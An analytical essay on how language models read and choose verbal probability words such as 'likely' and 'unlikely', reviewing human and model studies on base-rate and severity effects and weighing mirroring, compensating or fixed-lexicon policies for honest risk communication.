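Swapping S and F doesn't change the score. A model that gives success 70% and failure 40% scores +10, and so does one that gives success 40% and failure 70%. A positive score means only that the two estimates add up to more than 100%. GPT-5.4's average score of +10 could come from overestimating success, overestimating failure, or both.

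Cho and Koshiyama also compare each average with 50%, but this would show optimism only if the true chance of success in their scenarios averaged 50%. Their results are good evidence that models give inconsistent estimates for opposite outcomes, but not that models treat bad outcomes as more or less probable than good ones.

The inconsistency disappeared when a scenario stated the base rate, because the models just repeated that rate. This is reassuring, but copying a number is much easier than combining it with a word like "likely".

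### Choosing a word for a number

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how nine models put probabilities into words. Seven were open models, mostly small, and the other two were GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4. Each prompt contained 100 simulated predictions scattered around a central value, which ranged from 5% to 95% in steps of ten percentage points. The model had to describe the probability with one of the seven terms on the IPCC's scale.

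Of the six settings, the researchers classed floods, cancer and a severe allergic reaction to a drug as high stakes, a gamble as medium, and restaurant recommendations and sightings of the northern lights as low. They found no systematic effect of stakes in either direction, but warn that the settings are too unbalanced for a proper test.

This null result is even weaker evidence than the warning suggests, because the researchers compared calibration scores. These scores measure whether a model uses stronger words for higher probabilities, with a penalty for leaving some words unused. A model could move every word up a step for floods, calling a 55% chance of northern lights "about as likely as not" but a 55% chance of a flood "likely". The words would still be in the right order in both settings, so the scores could be almost the same despite a large severity effect.

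GPT-5.4's choices are more informative. It used a single word for each central value, and its results hardly depended on the setting. People's readings shift by about 8 points between severe and mild outcomes. The ten central values are only 10 points apart, so if GPT-5.4's boundaries between words had also moved by about 8 points, they would often have crossed a central value, and several of its words should have changed between settings.

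The settings differ in rarity and desirability as well as severity. Catastrophic floods are rarer than good restaurants, and the three high-stakes events are all unwelcome, while people hope for the others. Rarity and severity both tend to make human speakers choose stronger words, so their effects shouldn't cancel out here. But welcome events may also lead to stronger words, and tact could lead to a weaker one for cancer. Either could hide a severity effect in a comparison between settings.

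It's also unclear whether GPT-5.4 would be this consistent in ordinary writing. The seven terms come from the IPCC's well-known table of probability ranges, and a model that has learned the table can apply it to restaurants as easily as to floods. GPT-5.4 did follow the table closely, with an average error of 8 points from the midpoints of the ranges, compared with 24 to 41 points for most of the other models. A person who had memorised the table might do the same in this test and still write "a real risk" about a flood when free to choose any words.

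As an example of less constrained writing, Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT in June 2024 for headlines for two invented research summaries, both of which called the finding "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans cause climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between vaccines and autism. The second headline no longer reports how sure the scientists in the summary were, though many readers would prefer its caution. The example doesn't show an effect of severity, because the model's beliefs about the two claims could easily explain the difference.

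Models also use probability words to describe confidence in their own answers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the probabilities people assign to 115 expressions and compares them with how often models were right when they used those expressions. On one set of school maths problems, the probabilities people assigned were worse than chance at separating GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones.

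The researchers therefore fitted new numbers to each model's words, so as to predict which answers were correct. They conclude that models often use "possible" with much less uncertainty than people do. If each answer contains one expression and enough data are available, the fitted number is roughly

c(word) = correct answers with the word / all answers with the word

The fitted number depends on the questions as well as the word. Suppose a model is right in 80% of its answers containing "possible" on an easy test and in 40% of them on a hard one. The fitted number would be twice as high on the easy test, even if the model used the word for the same level of confidence in both tests and was overconfident on the hard one. A high number for "possible" may therefore partly reflect easy questions. Treating the fitted numbers as fixed meanings would be a mistake because the measurement itself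 has a base-rate problem.

### No test separates base rate from severity

No published experiment on language models seems to vary base rate and severity independently. The existing ones vary other things, or vary severity along with something else. Researchers in the field know about both effects. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes the human experiments when discussing what models' expressions of uncertainty lack, and Belem and colleagues list severity among the things they didn't explore.

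| Experiment | Some of the newest models tested | What changed apart from the word or number |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | GPT-4, ERNIE-4 | Language and the gender of the person described |
| Belem and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3 | Whether the statement was true |
| Jackson and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Severity and anxious wording |
| Petridis and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 | Whether the model had to explain its answer |
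| Cerda-Mardini and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Setting, including stakes, rarity and whether the event was welcome |

The experiments on how models read probability words in context are also the oldest, apart from Jackson and colleagues' work in early 2025. The results for recent models come from words shown without context or from a choice among seven listed terms, where context has the least opportunity to matter. GPT-5.4's steady word choices and the older chatbots' shifting numbers come from different tasks, so they don't show that newer models have stopped responding to context. A model could choose its own words by a fixed rule and still read other people's words differently in every setting.

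None of these experiments includes a GPT-6 model. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on base rates, but expressed every probability as a number. In a typical problem, a condition affects 1%, 10% or 30% of people, a test for it has a known error rate, and the model must calculate the probability that someone who tests positive has the condition. A model can solve this with Bayes' theorem without having a consistent way to interpret "likely" when a doctor says it.

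## What a model should infer from someone else's probability word

A model that summarises a patient's record or answers questions about a climate report has to decide what other people meant by their probability words. One option is mirroring, which for a reader means giving each word the number that people would give it in that sentence. The argument for it goes like this:

1. The model's task is to recover the speaker's estimate.
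2. Speakers choose different words for the same estimate, depending on the base rate and on how bad the outcome is.
3. A faithful reading must therefore vary with base rate and severity too.

In most summaries, translations and data extraction, the model's task is to recover the probability the speaker had in mind. If a doctor meant 5%, a summary that gives 10% is wrong, however bad the disease is. Sometimes a user instead wants to know how other people will read the word, or wants the model's own estimate.

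The conclusion also doesn't quite justify mirroring, which copies the shifts readers make. If speakers shift their words, the model should undo the speakers' shifts. The two methods give the same result only if readers correct for speakers by the right amount. Patt and Schrag thought they did, but the better-controlled experiments found that readers raise the number for severe outcomes. If speakers exaggerate and readers then raise the number further, a model that mirrors readers ends up further from the speaker's estimate than one that takes the word at face value.

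### Do speakers' words shift?

The claim about word choice needs evidence from speakers. The experiments with deafness and insomnia, and with the flat island and the cliffs, tested only readers, so they can't support it, however large the effects are.

The argument about base rates doesn't need the claim, because the inference account predicts that people will infer a higher probability from "likely" when the event is common, even if everyone uses the word in the same way. The account only requires speakers to have a rough idea of how common the event is.

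The evidence on how base rates affect word choice is contradictory. Patt and Schrag's students chose stronger words for a 10% chance of a hurricane than for a 10% chance of snow flurries, possibly because hurricanes are rarer. But Patt and Schrag also describe an experiment by Windschitl and Weber in which participants chose stronger words for the more common event. Participants read that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching mild malaria. They tended to choose terms like "somewhat unlikely" if the destination was Calcutta and "quite unlikely" if it was Honolulu, where people expect less malaria. If speakers generally talk like this, a given word stands for a lower number when the event is common, which would offset part of the base-rate effect. However, these participants were rating how likely the event seemed to them, and they might choose differently when passing on a forecast.

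Juanchich and Villejoubert (2009), in *How Do Speakers Choose Uncertainty Phrases to Express Guilt Probabilities?*, came closer to real communication. They gave 117 students in Toulouse a computer's forecast that a suspect had robbed a bank, either 20% or 80%, and asked them to put it into words for a police officer. The students then rated how well their own phrase fitted each probability. The best-fitting probability averaged 14% for the 20% forecast and 77% for the 80% forecast, so speakers who start with a definite number seem to convey it fairly well. Some students also read that the suspect had been implicated in an armed robbery or an insurance fraud. This background affected how strongly their phrases directed attention towards guilt (like "there is a chance") or towards innocence (like "it is not certain"), but the phrases for the suspected robber and the suspected fraudster didn't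 differ significantly.

Making an outcome worse doesn't make it more common, so a reading that shifts with severity is faithful only if speakers choose different words for more severe outcomes. The evidence so far points in both directions, since weather professionals raised the likelihood for severe effects, while polite speakers softened bad news.

Merz, Druzdzel and Mazur (1991), in *Verbal Expressions of Probability in Informed Consent Litigation*, reviewed more than 450 American court opinions and found that severity appeared to influence the words physicians used for the risks of medical procedures. But court testimony is an odd source of evidence about ordinary usage. The duty to tell a patient about a risk grows with its probability, so a physician accused of not mentioning one has a reason to choose a word that makes it sound unlikely.

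Clelland and Haigh (2023), in *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty when breaking bad news*, had 200 people imagine they were medical specialists and write a letter about a diagnosis, such as multiple sclerosis, to either the patient or the patient's family doctor. Letters to patients were about 20 words longer and had almost three times as many phrases like "unfortunately" or "I am afraid". They also had more hedges like "possibly", but that difference wasn't significant (p = 0.08). The writers seem to have softened the news mostly by sounding sorry rather than unsure. None of them worked in health care, though, and counting hedges can miss a switch from "probably" to "possibly".

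A model therefore has good reason to interpret a probability word differently depending on the base rate. It should assign the word a higher probability when the outcome is severe only in settings where speakers are known to understate bad news.

### Counting a base rate twice

The base rate can be misused when a reader applies it to a forecast that already accounts for it. Suppose a river floods in 5% of weeks. A forecaster starts from that 5%, looks at the water levels upstream, arrives at 70% and says that a flood is "likely" this week. The reader takes "likely" to mean 70%, remembers that floods are rare and averages 70% with 5%, which gives 37.5%.

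The reader has counted the base rate twice, because the forecaster's 70% already includes it. To move from 5% to 70%, the forecaster must have seen water levels that are about 44 times as probable before a flood as in other weeks. A reader who ends up at 37.5% treats them as only about 11 times as probable, and so discards most of what the forecaster learned. If the reader instead applies Bayes' theorem by starting again from 5% and treating the forecaster's odds of 7 to 3 as new evidence, the result is 11%, which is even further from the forecaster's 70%.

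A model should use the base rate only to infer which estimate the forecaster meant. Suppose "likely" fits estimates of 60%, 70% and 80% equally well. When floods are rare, a forecaster will reach 60% more often than 80%, so the model might give the three estimates probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its best guess is then 67%. If floods were common and the probabilities were reversed, it would be 73%. The base rate changes the guess, but can't move it far below the lowest estimate the forecaster would call "likely".

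If the forecaster forgot the base rate and looked only at the water levels, the model should think a flood is less probable than the forecaster does, but the forecaster still meant about 67%.

People do seem to adjust for context a second time. In the malaria experiment, all participants read the same number, 30%, and later tried to recall it. Patt and Schrag report that those who had read about Calcutta remembered higher numbers than those who had read about Honolulu. There was no vague word to interpret, so the destination shouldn't have changed the number they remembered. A model that copied human readers perfectly would make the same mistake.

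### When the model knows better

A model can make a similar mistake by letting its own knowledge affect how it interprets a speaker's probability word. Belem and colleagues found that models gave the same word a lower number when the speaker's statement was false. Part of that shift could be justified, because some speakers also know the truth.

Suppose a fraction s of the people who use a word about some statement know whether it is true, so their estimates are 0% or 100%. The rest have an average estimate of m percent, regardless of whether the statement is true. The correct reading is then 100s + (1 − s)m percent for true statements and (1 − s)m percent for false ones, a difference of 100s percentage points.

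The average gap of 7 points that the best models showed would therefore be right if 7% of speakers knew the answer for certain and used the word anyway. That could be true for a word like "possible", because people sometimes say "that's possible" about things they are sure are false, and speakers who are only fairly sure could add a little more to the gap. But the models' gap for "possible" was 49.5 points, which would require about half of the people who say "possible" to know the answer already. Even a small gap is hard to defend for "likely", because someone who says it's likely that Mars is the nearest planet to the sun has shown that they don't know the answer. The model can therefore infer almost nothing about their estimate from its own knowledge.

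Most of the models' shift was therefore probably a mistake for "possible", though some of it may have been reasonable for other vague words. People shifted less, but they may give too little weight to what speakers know.

### Four cases

The first case is a doctor's note that says "slight chance of stroke". No published table defines the phrase here, since the weather forecasters' definition covers only rain and snow. The model should start from the estimates that a doctor might plausibly have for this patient. With invented numbers:

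| Doctor's estimate | Probability before reading the note | Chance of writing "slight chance" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The average estimate, weighted by the last column, is 4.7%. If the model added 8 percentage points (the size of the severity effect for "possibly") because strokes are severe, it would get almost 13%, nearly three times as much. There's little reason to do that, since a note for colleagues doesn't need to be tactful and patients already tend to read too much into doctors' words. Healthcare in Europe describes a study at a hospital trust in Sheffield in which 57 clinicians and 290 patients interpreted seven expressions for the risk of a major complication around surgery. The patients tended to assign a much higher risk than the clinicians meant. A model that learned to interpret these expressions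 as the patients did would pass that error on to everyone who used its summaries.

The model should also use the base rate the doctor had in mind, which is the rate for someone of this patient's age and history on the day of the note. The model may not be able to tell what that rate was. In 1995, Wallsten and Budescu knew of no research that compared how speakers and listeners perceive the same context. The note may also leave out whether the chance is per year or over a lifetime, and that omission could easily matter more than any effect of severity. An honest answer would be something like "probably between 1% and 10%, but the note doesn't say over what period".

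An IPCC sentence is much easier to interpret. If the report defines "likely" as at least 66%, the model should read it that way, even though many readers would put it lower. The base rate can help the model guess where in the official range the estimate lies, but it shouldn't move the reading below 66%. Severity shouldn't affect the reading at all, because the authors chose the word from a table that ignores severity. The model also needs the right table, because the definition has changed. According to Patt and Schrag, "likely" meant 66–90% in the IPCC's 2001 report, while the later guidance extends the range to 100%. If a newspaper says that scientists think a drought is "likely", the definition may not apply, because the journalist may have chosen the word.

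A friend's casual message is the hardest to interpret. When Sirota and Juanchich asked people to describe a 50% risk to a friend, 42% of the 246 phrases they analysed came from the middle of the scale, 34% from above it and 24% from below it. So a friend who thinks the odds are even may call the chance "small" or "quite probable", and no formula can convert both phrases back to 50%.

The model could try to work out whether the friend was being tactful, but people aren't good at this either. Sirota and Juanchich note that listeners in earlier experiments thought speakers were mainly protecting themselves from blame, whereas most speakers in their own study said they only wanted to inform. The earlier speakers were experts, which may explain some of the difference. If the risk matters, the user should ask the friend.

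Finally, suppose a researcher asks a model to predict how survey respondents would answer if a doctor told them that deafness was "possible". The model should mirror the respondents, including any mistakes they make. If they count severity twice, correcting for that would make the prediction wrong.

A model should predict the distribution of people's answers, not just the average, and include human habits like rounding. In Belem and colleagues' experiment, even the most popular answer for each word matched a randomly chosen person's answer only about 28% of the time, averaged over the words. The models' answers varied less than people's did, and for GPT-4 this was still true when the researchers sampled its answers at random instead of taking the most probable one. Kucharski reports that one in five people who took his quiz rounded every estimate. The same model should be able to predict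 survey answers like these and still read the doctor's note as about 5%, because predicting survey answers and interpreting a note are different tasks.

### Passing the word on

Small errors in reading probability words grow when models summarise each other's summaries. Suppose a report calls a severe outcome "unlikely" and its author meant 20%. One model reads the word as 24%, a fifth too high, then picks a new word for that number. The next two models each raise the estimate by another fifth in the same way. The table also shows how the flood forecast changes if each reader averages the latest estimate with the 5% base rate.

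| | Inflated by a fifth | Averaged with a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 20% | 70% |
| After one reader | 24% | 37.5% |
| After two readers | 29% | 21% |
| After three readers | 35% | 13% |

A shift from 20% to 24% is hard to notice and is smaller than the 8-point severity effect in people. But after three steps the estimate is almost 15 points too high, and on the IPCC's scale the outcome has changed from "unlikely" to "about as likely as not". Errors of 4 points in random directions would typically add up to only about 7 points after three steps, and they would average out over many reports, which errors in one direction don't. A chain of copies of the same model is especially risky because they will all tend to shift the same way.

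The simplest fix is to keep the original word. If all three summaries say "unlikely", only the last reader has to interpret it, so an inflation of a fifth happens once and gives 24% instead of 35%. A synonym isn't always a safe replacement, even if it conveys the same probability. Juanchich and Villejoubert describe an experiment by Teigen and Brun with phrases that all meant about 30%. When a positive phrase described a treatment's chance of success, 90% of people recommended the treatment, compared with 32% when the phrase was negative. A summary that changes "there is some possibility it will work" to "it is doubtful that it will work" could change the decision.

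If a probability word's meaning depends on a table that the next reader won't see, the summary should keep the word and quote its definition beside it, as in "likely (which the report defines as at least 66%)". Patt and Schrag similarly recommend that scientists give the probability range with the word, since many readers won't check the table.

When the source doesn't define its probability word, the model can add its reading as a range. For example, it could report a doctor's "slight chance" as "a slight chance (probably 1–10%)". The model should always keep the original word and clearly mark the range as its own interpretation. Otherwise the next model may treat the 10% as the doctor's number.

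If the speaker is available, it's usually best to ask what they meant. The University of Oregon's *When doctors skip the numbers, patients may misjudge health risks* describes a paper recommending that doctors include numbers, because patients often overestimate risks they hear only in words. But Wallsten and Budescu report that people generally prefer words unless they have solid evidence or the occasion is important, so a friend who is pressed for a number may just make one up. It would be better to ask for a range and what it is based on.

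Sirota and Juanchich's *To what extent do politeness expectations shape risk perception?* found that listeners may still adjust the number upwards if they think the speaker is being polite or cautious. A model can at least avoid adding a second adjustment by reporting the speaker's number unchanged.

### Objections

A patient who pastes in a doctor's note and asks "How worried should I be?" wants to know the risk, and may not care what the doctor meant. The doctor may be wrong or the note may be out of date, so the model shouldn't answer only with the doctor's estimate. It should also give its own, using everything it knows, including test results that arrived after the note. It should keep the two estimates separate: "Your doctor probably meant about 5%. Given the scan you've had since then, I think it's closer to 15%." If the model silently reads the doctor's "slight chance" as 15%, the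 patient will think the doctor agrees with the model and will count one opinion as two.

Human readings of probability words are a reasonable starting point when a model has nothing better, but even a small set of speakers' words paired with their actual estimates should count for more. In conversations between friends or between doctors and patients, listeners' shifts may well contain knowledge about speakers that no experiment has measured, because people have listened to others all their lives, and this is a reason to mirror those shifts. However, listeners seldom find out what number the speaker had in mind, so they have little chance to correct their mistakes. The Sheffield patients' readings were far from what clinicians meant, and in the spinner experiments, listeners systematically read words as closer to 50% than speakers intended.

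A table that gives each probability word a fixed value is easier to check than a model that guesses each speaker's estimate. For a system that sorts thousands of reports, this could justify some loss of accuracy. The loss can be large for rare events, though. People without medical training read "unlikely" as about 18% on average, and a system that always used this number would badly overstate the risk of a complication that affects one patient in a thousand. A reasonable compromise is to store the original word, the fixed value and the model's guess separately, so that anyone who checks the result can see how much the context changed the estimate.

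## Which words a model should choose for its own estimates

When a model states its own estimate, it already has the number and only has to choose the words. Suppose it puts the chance of a grave complication at 20%, and grave and minor complications are equally common. In this invented example, readers take "very unlikely", "unlikely" and "a real chance" to mean 10%, 20% and 30% for a minor complication, and 10 points more for a grave one. Human speakers choose the phrase for the next higher probability when the outcome is grave.

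| Policy | Phrase for a 20% chance, minor | Phrase for a 20% chance, grave | What readers take the grave one to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | Unlikely | A real chance | 40% |
| Holding fixed | Unlikely | Unlikely | 30% |
| Compensating | Unlikely | Very unlikely | 20% |

Mirroring speakers means choosing a stronger word for a grave outcome, as they tend to do, while compensating for readers means choosing a weaker one so that they arrive at the right number. If a developer only asks a model to "allow for severity", it could describe the same 20% as either "a real chance" or "very unlikely".

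The two policies agree when an event is rare. Speakers may choose a stronger word for a given number, and a compensating model needs a stronger word because readers give each word a lower number. Most grave outcomes are also rare, so a compensating model has to work out the net effect of severity and rarity. Suppose the model's estimate is 20%, and severity adds 10 points to readers' interpretation of a word while rarity subtracts 15. Readers would then take "unlikely" to mean 15%, so the model should choose something slightly stronger. If it allowed only for severity and wrote "very unlikely", readers would think the chance was 5%.

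### Making a warning sound like a warning

The case for mirroring is that people talk this way. If a friend knew there was a 20% chance that your climbing rope would snap, you wouldn't expect them to call it "unlikely to snap". In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) argue that a 20% chance may seem unimportant in an everyday forecast but matters a lot when the event would do great damage. They add that calling such an event "unlikely" could stop people from preparing for it. They cite an earlier computer-game experiment in which players who read that a landslide was "unlikely" were less willing to evacuate than players who read that it had "a small probability".

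That experiment is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't support exaggeration, because the two phrases convey about the same probability.

Ordinary usage is also hard to copy because people don't agree on it. Harris, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *An Appropriate Verbal Probability Lexicon for Communicating Surgical Risks Is Unlikely to Exist*, asked 100 people to suggest phrases for ten probabilities that an ear, nose and throat surgeon might need to communicate. For 20%, "likely" and "unlikely" were equally popular, though the instructions gave half the participants "likely" as an example and the other half "unlikely", which may have made both more popular. A model that copies ordinary usage has to choose one of these words for 20%, even though many of its readers would use the opposite.

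Speakers also choose words differently in different settings, and some soften bad news. In a conversation about a diagnosis, a model that mirrors speakers could therefore call the 20% complication "very unlikely". A compensating model would choose the same phrase, though for an unrelated reason.

Using a stronger word for a worse outcome also mixes probability with importance. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of a minor complication and a 20% chance of a grave one. A model that mirrors human usage calls both "a real chance". The patient takes this to mean 30% for the minor complication and 40% for the grave one, and so wrongly concludes that the grave one is more likely. If the patient then weighs how bad each would be, they count severity twice.

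Readers add to the exaggeration with their own upward shift, which is how a 20% estimate becomes 40% in the table.

### Aiming at the reader's belief

The argument for compensating is that honesty depends on what the reader ends up believing. If nearly everyone takes "unlikely" to mean 30% for a grave complication, a model that has this information and still writes "unlikely" for a 20% estimate is knowingly giving them the wrong number. It is a weak defence that the word is correct according to a table they have never seen. Considerate people already choose words this way. For example, a pharmacist who knows that patients misread "common" on a leaflet will say something else.

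But the shift is an average, and readers differ. Suppose a model says "unlikely" to mean 20%, and half of readers add 20 points for a grave outcome while the other half add nothing. Half then believe 40% and half believe 20%. If the model compensates with "very unlikely", half believe 30% and half believe 10%. The average belief is now correct, but no reader holds it, and the average error is still 10 points. Compensating helps by removing the 20-point errors, but it also makes half of the readers think a grave risk is half as probable as it is, and underestimating a grave risk is often more harmful than overestimating it.

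Real readers differ by more than this, and a model can't predict from an outcome's severity alone which of them will interpret a probability word differently because of it.

Readers and other models that use a fixed lexicon such as the IPCC's fare worst, because they take "very unlikely" at its official value.

Compensation also stops working once readers know about it. Suppose a newspaper reports that a model uses weaker words for grave outcomes. Readers who see "very unlikely" already add 10 points for severity. Now they add another 10 to undo the model's adjustment, and arrive at 30%. To get them back to 20%, the model would need a phrase that ordinarily means 0%. Most readers would never see the article, so they would also interpret the same phrase differently from informed readers. If a developer kept the adjustment secret, it would look like manipulation when somebody found out.

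There is also too little evidence to set the size of the adjustment. The controlled experiments tested only a couple of phrases, and a model uses dozens. If the severity effect comes partly from readers expecting tact, it may be smaller when they don't expect tact from a chatbot. A model that compensated for the full effect seen with human speakers would then make grave outcomes seem less probable than it estimated.

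### Keeping the word constant

A model's estimates are easiest to predict and check when each probability word keeps a fixed meaning. Anyone can collect the outcomes the model called "unlikely" and see whether about 20% of them happened. If the word's meaning shifted with severity, the checker would first have to sort the outcomes by how bad they were, and people would disagree about the sorting.

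But a constant word doesn't produce a constant belief. Readers who see "unlikely" in the example still overestimate the grave complication by 10 points.

Publishing the lexicon helps less than one might hope. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 people sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability the authors had in mind. Some participants saw only the sentences, while others could also open the IPCC's table at any time. Two further groups saw a numerical range next to the probability word in every sentence. One group saw the official range, and the other saw a narrower range within it.

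Participants' best estimates fell outside the official range 53% of the time when the sentences contained no numbers, and still did so 41% of the time when they included numbers. The table that participants could open with a button made only a modest difference. Participants also gave a lowest and a highest plausible value for each word, and this whole range fitted inside the official one for 6% of those without the table and 13.5% of those with it.

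The median best estimates show where the numbers helped:

| Word | IPCC range | No number in the sentence | Number in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When a sentence gave no numbers, the typical reader took "very unlikely" to mean a probability no lower than "unlikely". Even when the sentence gave a range below 10%, the median answer for "very unlikely" was 17%.

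Awkward sentences may explain some of this. To get enough examples of the low words, the researchers rewrote four of the IPCC's sentences, and three of the six sentences with low words ended up with a double negative. One said it was "very unlikely" that heat waves and heavy rain "will not continue to become more frequent". Someone who answered 5% for the other two "very unlikely" sentences but misread this one and answered 90% would average 33%. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences with the same word, so double negatives are probably not the main reason. Some participants may have given their own view of the climate instead of the authors'.

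Few chatbot users will ever look for a table of the model's probability words, so most are like the participants who saw only the sentences. If a developer wants a fixed lexicon to work, the model's answers have to include the numbers as well as the words.

The values in the lexicon can matter more than the choice between the three policies. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on drug labels, including a study of 120 patients taking statins. On average, patients estimated the chance of a side effect at 34.2% when it was described as "common" and 8.1% when it was described with the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. The 26-point gap for "common" is more than three times the 8-point severity effect. A model that always used the European Commission's bands would be consistent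 but would badly mislead most patients.

A fixed lexicon for the public should therefore be based on how the public interprets each term, like the ranges that Ho and colleagues derived for the IPCC's terms. But one table won't suit everyone. In another study, Harris and colleagues asked 44 surgeons and 60 laypeople about ten phrases that surgeons use for risk, and the laypeople gave higher numbers for all ten.

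There may not be enough probability words to give each small risk its own entry in a table. Harris and colleagues asked people to suggest phrases for ten probabilities from 0.01% to 60%. Only 14 of the 94 people whose answers they analysed gave a different phrase for each. Eighteen people suggested "unlikely" for 10%, and 17 suggested it for 0.1%. Harris and colleagues conclude that surgeons should give numbers. They also mention the possible objection that a patient may make the same decision whether a risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, so a coarser scale would do. That may often be true, but it depends on the patient and the operation, so a model shouldn't assume it.

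### "Unlikely" or "a small chance"

A fixed lexicon still leaves a choice between phrases that convey the same number, and the difference between them is large. Juanchich and colleagues compared negative phrases like "unlikely" with positive ones like "a small probability" in eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one experiment, 802 people in Britain each read one of four IPCC statements about global warming reaching 3°C. They estimated how many of 100 climate scientists would agree with the statement, and said whether it made them think about the warming happening or not happening.

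| Statement about warming reaching 3°C | Scientists who would agree | Readers who thought about it happening |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely | 42 | 34% |
| There is a small probability | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability | 62 | 79% |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39% |

In another of the experiments, people took "unlikely" to mean 19% on average and "a small probability" to mean 15%, a difference that could be chance, so "unlikely" didn't do worse because it sounded less probable. Juanchich and colleagues point out that speakers often use negative phrases to contradict someone who seems overconfident. When people imagined a scientist in a televised discussion calling a temperature rise "unlikely", 53% thought the scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 26% when the scientist said "a small probability".

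If a model calls a 20% chance of a grave complication "unlikely", a patient may think that doctors disagree about it or that the model is dismissing the worry. "A small chance" sounds more like a warning and keeps the patient's attention on the complication without raising the estimate, which gives supporters of mirroring much of what they want.

The bare range, 10–33%, directed readers' attention in nearly the same way as "a small probability", so this positive phrase is closer than "unlikely" to what readers would get from the number alone. Choosing a phrase for where it directs attention would become spin if the model used positive phrases only to make people worry about particular risks. A better rule is to use them for any low-probability outcome that has real evidence behind it. "Unlikely" is still the right word for claims that lack support, such as the researchers' example, that the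 current climate change is natural.

It is unclear how far these results apply to chatbots. The participants were judging climate scientists, and the effect on perceived agreement was weaker for projections that went beyond what people already expected. This suggests that part of the effect comes from people who expect 3°C of warming and hear "unlikely" as denial. Patients may have no such expectation about a complication they have never heard of. The effect on worry is also unclear. The four statements in the table caused about the same level of concern, but in a later experiment with 873 people, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely".

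### A number, and then how bad it would be

The three policies conflict because each uses a single phrase to convey probability, severity and base rate. A model can usually avoid this by stating them separately, for example: "I'd put the chance of permanent hearing loss at about 20%, or 20 in every 100 people in your situation. If it happens, you would probably need a hearing aid." The patient can then weigh the probability against the consequences. If the usual chance is 5%, the model can add that 20% is four times as high. Some people use "likely" to mean "more than expected", and the comparison conveys that without the ambiguity.

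It's less clear whether the model should also include a probability word. Budescu and colleagues recommend giving both, since some readers prefer words and others prefer numbers. But Harris and colleagues describe several later experiments in which people still misread a probability word when a numerical range followed it, though putting the number first partly fixed this. In another experiment they mention, adding words to numerical ranges brought no benefit. According to Yang and colleagues, in a trial of 339 people, estimates were higher for every side effect of the cancer drug paclitaxel when the leaflet combined words with numbers, and four of the differences were statistically significant.

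A model should give the number first and can often leave out the probability word. Words are more useful for evaluating a number than for restating it. Harris and colleagues cite studies in which labels such as "borderline" or "fair" helped people remember test results or use figures about hospitals. They add that a patient must be able to tell that the label is an evaluation. "20%, which is high for this operation" is clear, but "a high risk (20%)" could leave the patient unsure whether "high" describes the probability or the harm.

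The number shouldn't be more precise than the model's knowledge. If the evidence only supports a range of 10% to 30%, the model should give that range. Readers pay attention to its width. In Budescu and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the narrower ranges gave much narrower ranges of their own. For "very likely", for example, their ranges were 11 points wide, compared with 23 points for people who saw the official range.

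A model should describe the consequences plainly, because a vivid account of a disaster might make the disaster seem more probable. It should also state what would happen and let the reader decide how bad that is, since people disagree about severity, even about whether deafness is worse than insomnia.

Giving a number doesn't remove the influence of context. Windschitl and Weber found that the same percentage can feel more or less certain in different settings. A number also doesn't guarantee that readers will estimate accurately, and the statin patients who saw the number for "rare" gave an average estimate of 2.1%, about twenty times the top of the official range.

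Readers who struggle with numbers need more help than a percentage gives them. Harris and colleagues recommend more research on visual aids, which improve understanding most for these readers. For the hearing-loss example, the aid could be a grid of 100 figures with 20 coloured in. They also cite a review that advises against ever using the "1 in X" format, because people find it hard to compare 1 in 50 with 1 in 200. With a common denominator, these become 20 in 1,000 and 5 in 1,000, so the larger number is the larger risk. But in one study that Yang and colleagues describe, giving risks as counts of people made estimates more accurate for only two of four side effects.

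Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can ask what the reader has understood and try again. For someone who finds any number confusing, it could say, "Most people in your situation don't lose their hearing. But it happens often enough that you should plan for it." This is less precise than a number, but it mentions both possibilities instead of relying on one ambiguous word.

Most of the evidence for using numbers is about how well people understand them. Yang and colleagues found no study showing that better labels led to fewer medication errors or less harm. Giving a number for every small uncertainty would also make a model's answers tiresome to read. "Probably" is enough when someone asks whether a café will be busy on Tuesday.

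### What developers' rules allow

Some AI companies publish the rules they want their models to follow, and these rules affect the choice. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models. It asks Claude to be calibrated, which includes not conveying a belief with more or less confidence than Claude has. It also forbids Claude to try to create a false impression by any means, including "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis, misleading implicature". (Implicature is what a sentence suggests without stating it.)

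Mirroring fits these rules badly. A model that describes a 20% chance as "a real chance" because the outcome is grave makes that outcome sound more probable than its own estimate. Understating the chance out of tact also misleads. Anthropic gives the example of someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness and who asks if they could have done something differently. Claude can point out that hindsight makes things clearer than they were at the time, but it shouldn't deceive the person to make them feel better. Similarly, a model can speak kindly about a complication without changing the probability it gives.

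Keeping a probability word's meaning fixed, whatever the event's base rate or severity, seems to be allowed, since a model that uses a word in its normal sense isn't trying to mislead anyone. This is harder to defend if the model could easily add a number and knows that most readers will misunderstand the word.

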